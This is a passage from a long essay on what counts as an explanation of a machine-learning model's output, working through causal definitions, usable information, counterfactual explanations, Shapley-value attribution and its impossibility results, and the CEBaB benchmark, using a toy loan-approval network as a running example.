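Creel is discussing paths through a program, but a similar problem arises for the causal definition, which requires only information about how changes to the input change the output. A table listing every possible prompt with the model's answer to each would contain every truth about how changing the prompt would change the answer. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every prompt is 20 tokens long, the table would have 50,000²⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁴, which is roughly 10¹⁴ rows for every atom in the observable universe.

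Nobody who received the table would learn why the model produced its output. Yet the table gets a perfect score if we measure an explanation by the number of possibilities it rules out, as we did for the letters to the refused applicant, because it leaves only one function that the model could be computing.

Most people who ask why a model gave an answer would not accept its weights as a complete explanation that leaves interpretability researchers nothing to explain. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's view would allow the table to count as an explanation that is merely too large for anyone to understand. But the weights determine every row of the table, so they would then be a complete explanation too.

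Network A's table has only eight rows, so someone who memorised them could answer any question about changed applications. The rule "(I and not D) or G" seems more informative, but it contains the same information in a form that takes less work to use. For example, debt affects the output only for applicants with a high income and no guarantor, which is easier to see from the rule than by comparing rows of the table.

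To fix this, the causal definition could require that the recipient be able to use the information with less effort than running the model would take. Handing over the weights would then explain nothing by itself, because the only obvious way to get predictions from them is to run the model.

The repair has to count the work of taking in an explanation as well as the work of making each prediction from it. If we counted only the work per prediction, the giant table would be an excellent explanation. With its rows in order, looking up an answer would take about 20 steps, one for each token of the prompt, while the model needs around 280 billion operations to process the same prompt. Once we include the work of taking in the explanation, the giant table fails by an enormous margin, the weights of a large model also fail, and network A's eight-row table passes. Someone who objects to network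 A's table passing probably wants an explanation to describe the inside of the network, which is a separate requirement.

The requirement also fits Hase's reason for looking beyond test data. He told Filan that nobody can test every situation that matters. A test with a million different prompts would cover one in every 10⁸⁸ rows.

### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to what the observer can compute. Its first example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are worthless to an observer who cannot break it.

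Let Y be what the observer wants to predict and X the evidence. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use, each of which takes the evidence, or no evidence, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is

H_𝒱(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in 𝒱 can achieve

where f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and 1 bit for a probability of one half. H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who has no evidence. The *usable information* is the difference:

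I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

The definition requires that the observer always be free to ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative on average. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

In the loan example, suppose that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and a clerk wants to predict network A's decisions. Without the application form, the clerk can only give approval a probability of 5/8, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty. Using the whole form would remove all uncertainty, but this clerk can consider only two entries at a time. The best pair is guarantor and income, or equally, guarantor and debt. With the first pair, the clerk is unsure only about applicants with a high income and no guarantor. They are a quarter of the total and have an even chance of approval, so 0.25 bits of uncertainty remain.

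A colleague then adds a fourth entry to the form, the value of h. This adds no information in Shannon's sense, because h follows from the income and the debt. But the clerk can now predict every decision from h and the guarantor.

| What the clerk receives | Shannon information about the decision | Information the clerk can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The form (I, D, G) | 0.954 bits | 0.704 bits |
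| The form and h | 0.954 bits | 0.954 bits |

The colleague has done part of the computation for the clerk. By the data processing inequality, no processing of the evidence can increase its Shannon information. Xu and colleagues show that processing can increase usable information, for example by decrypting a message or turning an image's pixels into features from which a simple classifier can read off the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap inside networks, where activations that encode something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information about it but little that a given observer can use. The same paper defines the usable information that one variable provides beyond another. In the clerk's case, h provides an extra 0.25 bits beyond the form.

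Evidence can make an individual prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual predictions, which is negative when the observer would have predicted better without the evidence. For example, suppose a clerk reads only the income entry for an applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. Before reading it, the clerk gives the refusal a probability of 3/8, which carries a penalty of 1.42 bits. The high income lowers the probability to 1/4 and raises the penalty to 2 bits, so the entry has a value of −0.58 bits to the clerk even though it is accurate.

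The formula is incomplete as a definition of explanation because it assumes that the observer already uses the best rule in 𝒱. For a fixed network, that rule already reflects how the network behaves, so a sentence that is the same for every applicant, such as "A guarantor is always enough", would contain no usable information. To measure what such a sentence adds, we have to treat the network as unknown. The person who knows only that network A refused one applicant regards all 128 remaining tables as possible. If they are equally likely, each of the other seven decisions is uncertain by 1 bit. The sentence settles four of them and leaves three open, so the average uncertainty falls to 3/7 of a bit. The sentence therefore provides 0.57 bits per prediction, but only to someone who can apply it.

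It is also unclear who should choose 𝒱. A loan applicant, a programmer and another AI model can use different rules, so the same text could be an explanation for one of them and useless to another. Xu and colleagues see making such assumptions explicit as an advantage of their measure, and they prove that one can estimate it from a sample, with known error bounds, if the rules in 𝒱 are not too complex. Sampling helps because nobody can list 10⁹⁴ prompts. Researchers also can't list all the prediction rules a person can use, so in practice they ask people or models to make predictions and count how many are right. Someone who could run a 7-billion-weight model in their head could get every prediction from the weights, so the third step of the full-record argument would be much harder to reject, at least for that reader.

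### When no short explanation exists

The corrected definition requires an explanation that is short enough to understand and takes little effort to use. Such an explanation is not guaranteed to exist, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that there may be none for the most capable networks.

Lillicrap and Kording begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. No comparable set of rules is known for Go, although people have long tried to capture the game in instruction books. A few good rules help a little, but much of what a strong player needs is in the many other rules. Lillicrap and Kording expect other difficult tasks to be similar, because most of a capable system's information comes from the world, and much of the world is peculiar. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns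 often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. As evidence, they report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

The code that defines and trains such a network, by contrast, can take fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, the best description of a network consists of its architecture, its learning rule and its loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. They add that researchers may eventually find a useful intermediate language for trained networks, but that this may also be impossible, or possible only for a future intelligence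 greater than ours.

Lipton had already disputed the claim that training is the part we understand. He writes that the optimisation procedures for neural networks are powerful, but that we don't understand how they work and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. The disagreement may be partly about what "understand" means. Lillicrap and Kording value the training code because it lets people build variants and solve new problems with them, which people can do without knowing why the procedure succeeds.

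A bigger problem for explaining an output is that the recipe is the same for every output. The code that trained a bank's model to refuse an applicant would have produced a model that approves her if the training data had been different, so the code doesn't explain why the bank refused her rather than approved her. Adding the training data would supply the missing information, but Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could meaningfully take in all the data, so the applicant would only be replacing a full record of the computation with a full record of the training that she couldn't understand either.

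There is also some evidence that networks can be simpler than their size suggests. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to handle new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at the same time, as if it had replaced stored examples with something more compact. The best-known instances, however, are small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, which a short rule can solve. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions, but that network is linear and its pattern of connections forces the result. Reducing activity to a few dimensions also need not bring much insight, since Jonas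 and Kording reduced their chip to six signals without learning much about how it worked.

Larger models might be easier to explain. Hase told Filan about researcher Chris Olah's idea that small networks rely on makeshift tricks, while more capable ones may use concepts closer to our own. Lillicrap and Kording predict nearly the opposite, that broadly capable systems will be harder to compress than specialised ones. Both could be right if the concepts become more familiar while the number of facts keeps growing.

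Another reply is that the causal definition requires less. Lillicrap and Kording want a short description that could play Go or recognise photographs. An explanation of one output doesn't have to do that. "A guarantor is always enough" could not replace network A, but it tells us the decision for half of all applicants. Lillicrap and Kording would object that partial knowledge is useless on a large scale. There are more than 10^(10⁴⁸) possible games of Go, and learning something that rules out half of them makes no practical difference. This is a fair criticism of Lewis's standard, which counts ruling out any hypothesis as giving information. But a general statement can rule out far more than half of the possibilities. If a sentence correctly predicts a language model's answer to one prompt in a hundred, it gives us the answers in 10⁹² rows of the giant table.

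Whether an output has a short explanation depends on how regular the model's behaviour is around the inputs someone cares about, so it may vary between outputs. When a model answers that Honus Wagner played baseball, for example, the explanation may be little more than that it stored this fact.

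## What caused a single output

Any one decision of network A has seven possible changed inputs, so an applicant could be told what the network would output for each. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many changed inputs to list, so whoever explains an output has to choose what to report. They can name the causes of the output, describe the smallest change that would have reversed it, or give every input a score. These methods often disagree, even on a network with three inputs.

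### The but-for test and its repairs

Courts often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. To apply this test to a network, we change one input and check whether the output changes. The test works for the refused applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, because either low debt or a guarantor would have prevented the refusal.

The but-for test fails for the applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor, or 1,0,1 in the order I, D, G. If the income had been low or the debt high, the loan would still have been approved because of the guarantor. The high income and low debt would also have been enough without the guarantor. No single change alters the approval, so by this test none of the three inputs caused it. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl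 Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, when either would have been enough.

The definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 lets us apply the but-for test in a situation that differs from the actual one. If we suppose that the applicant's income was low, for example, the decision does depend on the guarantor. The definition also requires that the output still occur in the supposed situation when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if we also restore the actual values of variables that we had not altered. Under this original definition, the high income, the low debt and the guarantor are each a cause of the approval.

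Allowing ourselves to suppose other facts can make odd things count as causes. In an example Halpern describes, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The loan rule has the same form. Suppose an applicant has low income, low debt and a guarantor. If the causal model contains only the inputs and the decision, her low debt counts as a cause of the approval, although it could not have helped her given her low income. Halpern and Pearl updated the definition in 2005 because of the prisoner example.

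In the modified definition of 2015, we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. A set of values is a cause if changing all of them, with some other variables held in this way, would have prevented the output, and if no smaller set would do. Among the inputs for the applicant 1,0,1, the high income and the guarantor together are one cause, and the low debt and the guarantor together are another, because changing either pair leads to a refusal. Changing income and debt together does not, since the guarantor remains. Halpern calls each member of such a pair *part of a cause* and thinks these parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes.

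The modified definition distinguishes a fire that needed only one of its two sources from a fire that needed both, whereas the original definition gives the same two causes in each case. But the modified definition can produce a very long list of causes. In another of Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Each group of eight of the winner's voters is a cause of the victory, and there are 24,310 such groups.

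The answer also depends on the units between the inputs and the output. Suppose we rebuild network A with another inner unit, b, which is 1 when there is a guarantor and h is 0, and let the network approve when h or b is 1. All eight decisions stay the same. For the applicant 1,0,1, h is 1 and b is 0. If we hold b at 0 and lower the income, h becomes 0 and the network refuses. The high income is therefore now a cause by itself, as is the low debt, and the guarantor is no longer part of any cause.

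Halpern makes the same change to the forest fire example and considers the result a merit, because adding such a variable shows that the modeller is interested in how the fire came about. But nobody chooses whether a trained network contains b. We would have to look inside the network to find out, so facts about how changes to the input change the output can't settle what caused an output in Halpern's sense.

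*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) applies this literature to explainable AI (XAI). Beckers prefers short counterfactual explanations, though he points out that often there aren't any. Changing every input will usually change the output, but an explanation that involves too many variables is of little use. He therefore starts from what was sufficient for the output. A good sufficient explanation is a set of actual values that guarantees the output and contains nothing superfluous. When the inputs don't affect one another, as in the loan example, the actual causes by Beckers's definition are the members of such sets.

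The approval of 1,0,1 has two good sufficient explanations: "the guarantor was enough" and "the high income and low debt were enough". All three inputs are therefore causes, as under the original definition. But for the applicant with low income, low debt and a guarantor, the low debt is not a cause, because only the guarantor was sufficient.

Beckers argues that such causes can guide action even when no single change would have reversed the decision. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. One applicant has an income of 250,000 and deposited 50,000. She would have received the loan whatever her income, so her income is not a but-for cause. But her income would have been enough without any savings, whereas an income of 200,000 would not. This is useful to know if she is thinking of taking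 a job that pays 200,000 and spending her savings.

For the applicant with inputs 1,0,1, someone who has Beckers's list of sufficient sets, and knows that it is complete, can work out six of the other seven decisions. The complete list of pairs from the modified definition gives the same six, and neither list determines the decision for the applicant who differs in all three inputs. The choice between the lists therefore depends on which is easier to use. An applicant who wants to know whether her approval is safe can use "the guarantor was enough" directly, while the pairs would help someone who wants to know how she could have lost it.

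### The nearest changed input

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know what would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling the applicant, for example, that the bank refused them at an income of £30,000 but would have lent to them at £45,000. Such an explanation gives the actual values of some input variables, alternative values for them, and the different output the model would have returned if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change to the input is as small as possible.

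To find it, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and search over inputs. If x is the actual input, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance, the changed input x′ solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an x′ whose output differs from the target y′, and the second penalises distance from x. The search finds the best x′ for an initial λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, which can serve as alternative explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier, solves the same problem.

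The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they asked what would have lowered the prediction to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them a lot seemed cheap. They recommend another distance:

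d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies in the data. With this distance, the student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter. The formula needs some repair for yes-or-no inputs, though. If more than half of all applicants have no guarantor, the median absolute deviation of that input is 0, and the formula divides by zero.

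The refused applicant has low income, high debt and no guarantor (0,1,0). A guarantor would have changed the decision. So would higher income and lower debt together, but neither alone. Adding a guarantor is the nearest change if d counts changes, but the other two together are nearer if d measures effort and a guarantor is harder for this applicant to get than both of them. Network A is the same under either definition of d, so the network alone doesn't determine which change is nearest.

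Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen according to what the person can change and what the explanation is for. They name three purposes: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to get a better one in future. To help an applicant get a better decision, the bank should mention a change she could make. Mentioning a guarantor would not help her if she knows nobody willing to sign. To contest the decision, she needs to know which entries to check for mistakes. If the bank had recorded both her income and her debt wrongly, a letter that mentioned only the guarantor would not lead her to the errors.

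Knowing both changes also helps with understanding the model. "A guarantor would have been enough" settles one of the seven other decisions and leaves 64 possible tables. If the bank adds that a higher income and lower debt would together have been enough, but neither alone, only 8 remain. It seems best to report both changes here. With many inputs there may be thousands of minimal changes, and the choice of which to report then has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

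A single counterfactual can also mislead by omitting factors that affected the output. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their exam scores and also changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to those predictions. Similarly, a letter about a guarantor doesn't show that the debt made no difference.

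All of these counterfactuals hold the other inputs fixed, which an applicant often can't do. Beckers imagines a bank that refuses someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. With savings fixed, she would have needed an income of just over 100,000. But savings rise with income in this example, so an income of just over 85,000 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues leave out such links between inputs partly because accurate models of them are hard to build. They also argue that the links don't matter for finding errors in the data, since correcting a mistyped income doesn't add to anyone's savings. The links do matter to someone planning what to do next.

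### A score for every input

*Feature attribution* avoids choosing among changes by giving each input a number for its share in the output. Many of these methods use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them we need a baseline, another input to compare with. We turn the baseline into the actual input by changing one feature at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change at its step over all possible orders:

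φⱼ = average over all orders of [output just after changing feature j − output just before]

We can explain the approval of 1,0,1 by comparing it with the refused applicant 0,1,0. The three features that differ can be changed in six orders. Adding the guarantor changes the decision to approval in the four orders where it comes first or second, because neither a high income nor low debt is enough alone. In the other two orders, the guarantor comes last and the decision changes at the second step, which is income in one order and debt in the other. The scores are therefore 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and debt. They add up to 1, the difference between approval and refusal.

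These numbers measure how much of the change in output would occur, on average, at each feature's step if we turned the baseline applicant into this one by changing features one at a time in a random order. That is information about changed inputs, but it combines several changes into one number. An applicant who sees 2/3 beside "guarantor" may well conclude that she would have been refused without one, when she would in fact have been approved.

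The scores also depend on the baseline, as the table shows for the same approval.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt, no guarantor | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Low income, low debt, no guarantor | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| High income, high debt, no guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average over all eight applicants | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

None of these rows is wrong. Low debt gets a score of 0 in the second row because the baseline applicant also has low debt, so there is no difference to explain.

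### Same scores, opposite behaviour

Network A makes the same decisions as a scheme that gives 1 point for a high income, −1 for high debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves applicants with at least 1 point. Suppose a second bank uses the same points but requires at least 2. It lends only to people who have a guarantor and also have a high income or low debt.

| | Approval at 1 point (network A) | Approval at 2 points |
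|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1,0,1 | approve | approve |
| The same applicant without the guarantor | approve | refuse |
| Applicant 0,1,0 | refuse | refuse |
| The same applicant with a guarantor | approve | refuse |
| Scores of 1,0,1 against 0,1,0 (income, debt, guarantor) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

The scores are identical, but the questions an applicant is most likely to ask about a guarantor have opposite answers at the two banks. The decisions for 1,0,1 and 0,1,0 alone leave 64 possible tables, and the scores reduce these to six. If we also assume that a higher income, lower debt or a guarantor never hurts an applicant, only the tables of these two banks remain, so we still can't tell from the scores whether the approved applicant needed her guarantor.

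Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

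Two of the most widely used methods have both properties. SHAP calculates Shapley values, usually with the training data as the baseline. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

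Under these conditions, every combination of score and behaviour near the input occurs in some model in the class. For example, suppose a model has one input, income, and we explain its output at 50,000 against a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(50,000) − f(0). One model's approval probability rises steadily from 0.2 at zero income to 0.6 at 50,000, and keeps rising. Another model's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at 40,000, then falls to 0.6 at 50,000 and keeps falling. Income gets a score of 0.4 in both models, but a small raise would increase the applicant's chance of approval under the first and reduce it under the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because we can choose models that ignore all but one input.

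Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on what a user can infer. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output varies near the input, for instance that it rises with income or that it falls. *Specificity* is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that for every decision rule

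specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the scores. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew the second conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

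As stated, the theorem does not apply to the loan example, because the inputs there have only two values. Its authors think it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The example of the two banks shows the same failure directly.

### What defenders can reply

One objection is that the theorem shows only that misleading models exist, and training may not produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the methods work on linear models and that, despite the theorem, real data and training could still help. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores had correctly indicated the direction of the effect and which features had large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random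 guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tables but no better than guessing on images. These results weaken the objection considerably, at least for small changes to one feature.

Defenders of Shapley values can also say that the scores were never meant to predict the effect of such changes. The scores divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, and they do that correctly. Beckers takes a related view, that feature attribution is appropriate for explaining the model's own behaviour but not for guiding action. However, whether the second bank would have refused the applicant without her guarantor is a question about the model's own behaviour, and on the causal definition, an explanation of the approval should help to answer it. Defenders who reply this way can therefore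 keep Shapley values as a summary, but they have to admit that the values can leave out what many people want explained.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result of its own, for very simple functions of correlated features, but also a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones. Grouping would not make the Shapley values differ between the two banks in the loan example. If we treat income and debt as one feature, that feature and the guarantor each get 1/2 at both banks, although the first bank requires only one of them and the second requires both.

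A more promising idea is to choose a baseline that suits the question. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, proposes "rational Shapley values", which keep the mathematical guarantees but choose the baseline according to a person's beliefs and preferences. In one of his examples, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. The method therefore compares them with different parts of the data and gives them different scores.

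This works for the two banks. If the applicant wants to know whether she needed her guarantor, the right baseline is herself without one. The guarantor's score is then 0 at network A and 1 at the second bank, and both are correct. But to calculate it, we only have to run each model on 1,0,0 and compare the decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. The number of runs needed depends on the question. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability, whether small changes to ten pixels can noticeably affect the output. This number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

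## Which changes to the input count

Under the causal definition, an explanation of f(x) gives information about f(x′) for changed inputs x′, but the definition doesn't specify which changed inputs to consider. This choice matters even for network A, which has only seven. "Debt makes no difference" is true if we consider only applicants with a guarantor, but false if we consider all applicants. For a model that reads job applications, we could delete a word, alter one letter, or rewrite the whole text as if the applicant had left school earlier. A claim about what makes a difference may hold for some of these changes but not others, so it has no definite meaning until we specify the set of changes.

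Researchers disagree about whether the changed inputs must be realistic, whether to change raw values, such as pixels, or concepts that people recognise, and whether everything else should stay fixed or adjust as it would in the world.

### Deleted words and impossible applicants

Researchers often test which words mattered to a text classifier's prediction by removing some of them and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. They have to replace the removed words with something, such as a special MASK token or a vector of zeros, and the resulting texts may be *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they don't come from the distribution of the training data.

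*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a MASK token. Because that token never occurred in training, the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Every importance score that uses this output as its point of comparison also depends largely on them.

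The same thing can happen in the loan example. Suppose the bank's software marks a deleted debt entry with −1. For the applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor, network A then computes I − D = 0 − (−1) = 1, so h becomes 1 and the network approves the loan. Suppose a second network gives income a weight of 2 in h and raises the threshold of h to 2. It makes the same decisions as network A for all eight kinds of real applicant, so training on real applicants could have produced either network. But with the debt entry deleted, the second network computes 2 × 0 − (−1) = 1, which is below its threshold, and it refuses the loan. Deleting the entry therefore makes debt look decisive in one network and irrelevant in the other.

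Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but the score partly reflects a random seed. To fix this, they propose *Counterfactual Training*, which adds a second copy of each training text with words removed at random and the same correct label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

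*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence when we remove the words that an explanation picks out. Counterfactual Training also reduced this drop by as much as 24.16 points for the best explanations that a random search found. Hase and colleagues think that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. If so, part of the original drop occurred because text with missing words was unfamiliar to the model.

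However, a model with this extra training is a different model, so it can't explain the decisions of one that a bank already uses. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that when accuracy falls after a deletion, the cause is not ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction. They were responding to an earlier argument that we can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the fall. By the same reasoning, network A's approval of the applicant with a debt of −1 is a fact about network A, though a reader will probably mistake it for a fact about debt.

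### Generating realistic changes

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to restrict the changes to the input, without changing the model. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues argue that a change in the output is only meaningful if the changed input could occur naturally in the data. They give the example of a loan applicant who learns that he would have been approved with a negative number of late payments.

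They train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic data from a few independent numbers called *latent factors*. Some of these, α, should affect the classifier's output. The others, β, account for the rest of the variation in the data. If the classifier detects the colour of a shape, for example, α should come to control the colour and β the shape. To explain the classifier, we vary α and look at how the generated images change. The training looks for the generator that maximises

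C(α, Y) + λ · D

where C is the causal influence of α on the classifier's output Y, D measures how closely the generated data resemble the real data, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too low, the generator produces combinations that never occur. If it is too high, the requirement of realism overwhelms the search for what influences the classifier.

The influence C is the average, over settings a of α and the resulting outputs y, of

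log₂ [ p(y | do(α = a)) / p̄(y) ]

where p̄(y) is the probability of y averaged over all settings of α. It tells us how many bits we learn about the output from hearing what value someone gave to α. If we treat the inputs of the loan example as the factors and all eight applicants as equally common, the guarantor has an influence of 0.55 bits on network A's decision, while income and debt have 0.05 bits each. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer this measure to an average effect because an average can miss real influence. For example, a factor might push half of all approval probabilities from 0.5 to 0 and the other half to 1, leaving the average where it was.

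Because the latent factors are independent, C equals the mutual information between α and Y, which is easier to estimate. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that mutual information in general measures correlation, and that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling assumptions. The explanation also depends on the generator, a trained network that may misrepresent which inputs are realistic.

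Unrealistic inputs are also worth testing. The bank would want to know that network A will lend to people it should refuse if the bank's software ever sends −1 for a missing entry. Tests on realistic inputs can also fail to show what a model relies on. Suppose that a bank's form asks about income and car ownership, and that in its data everyone with a high income owns a car and nobody else does. Tests on realistic applicants can't show whether the model uses the income entry or the car entry. Testing a form that combines a high income with no car would show which one it uses, and the answer will matter as soon as the bank expands to a city where people with high incomes often don't own cars.

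It seems wrong to always exclude unrealistic inputs. Someone who wants to know how the model treats ordinary applicants should use realistic changes, but someone who wants to know which entries it relies on or how it might fail may need unrealistic ones. Either way, the explanation should state what replaced the original values.

### Pixels and reasons

Searching for the smallest input change that alters a model's output can give a loan applicant a reason for a refusal, but on images the same search produces adversarial examples. Browne and Swift ask why the result explains the loan decision but is baffling for images.

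Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons why adversarial examples don't serve as explanations. The first is that research on adversarial examples uses unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers have changed only a single pixel, which in most cases still made the network misclassify the image but explained nothing. The second is that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images and so don't represent possible worlds. But researchers have printed such images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and classifiers still got them wrong. Someone could also deliberately place such images in the world.

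Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the changed numbers mean. People understand income and grade average and might consider them as grounds for a decision, even if only to object to them. The redness of one pixel is not a ground for calling a picture a building. The computation operates on a list of numbers in both cases, so improving it can't supply the missing meaning.

They conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics". This is stricter than Lewis's standard, which a one-pixel change meets because it is true information about what would have changed the output. Someone who learns that one pixel decided the label of this photograph can probably predict nothing about the next photograph. But the one-pixel change is the right information for a developer who wants to know whether people could fool the classifier.

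A good counterfactual needs units that people understand and a model that behaves regularly when those units change. A model might refuse a loan at an income of £30,000, approve it at £30,001 and refuse it again at £30,002. Applicants understand income, but telling one of them "You would have been approved with one pound more" would help no more than a counterfactual about a single pixel.

For image classifiers, Browne and Swift suggest searching for changes to hidden units whose meaning is known. In their invented example, a picture is labelled "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has a value of 0.32. If the value had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They admit that most units seem to lack a clear meaning. For example, researchers found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

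### Editing one concept in a review

With text, people can change a concept by rewriting the input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *CEBaB*, which they believe was the first large benchmark to test explanations against the effects of actual changes to natural text. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change how the writer felt about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), or to remove any mention of it, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other people checked each edit, and five rated each text from one to five stars.

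In a made-up example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The rating falls to two stars if the lobster becomes terrible and rises to five if the waiter becomes friendly.

For a classifier f that predicts the stars, the effect of changing a concept in one review is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Since f gives a score to each of the five ratings, the effect is a list of five differences. An explanation method receives the original review and the intended change and estimates this list. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects.

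Abraham and colleagues compared several leading methods with a simple baseline. To estimate how the classifier's output would change if a review called the food bad, the baseline finds another real review that does so and has the same opinions on the other three aspects. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the second. Most of the methods did no better than the baseline, even though some had access to the classifier's weights. This is a serious failure for methods meant to show how much each concept matters to the classifier.

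The benchmark is also limited because its reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and its edits record what crowdworkers thought a reviewer would have written. The instruction to keep everything else the same also settles a question that the loan example leaves open.

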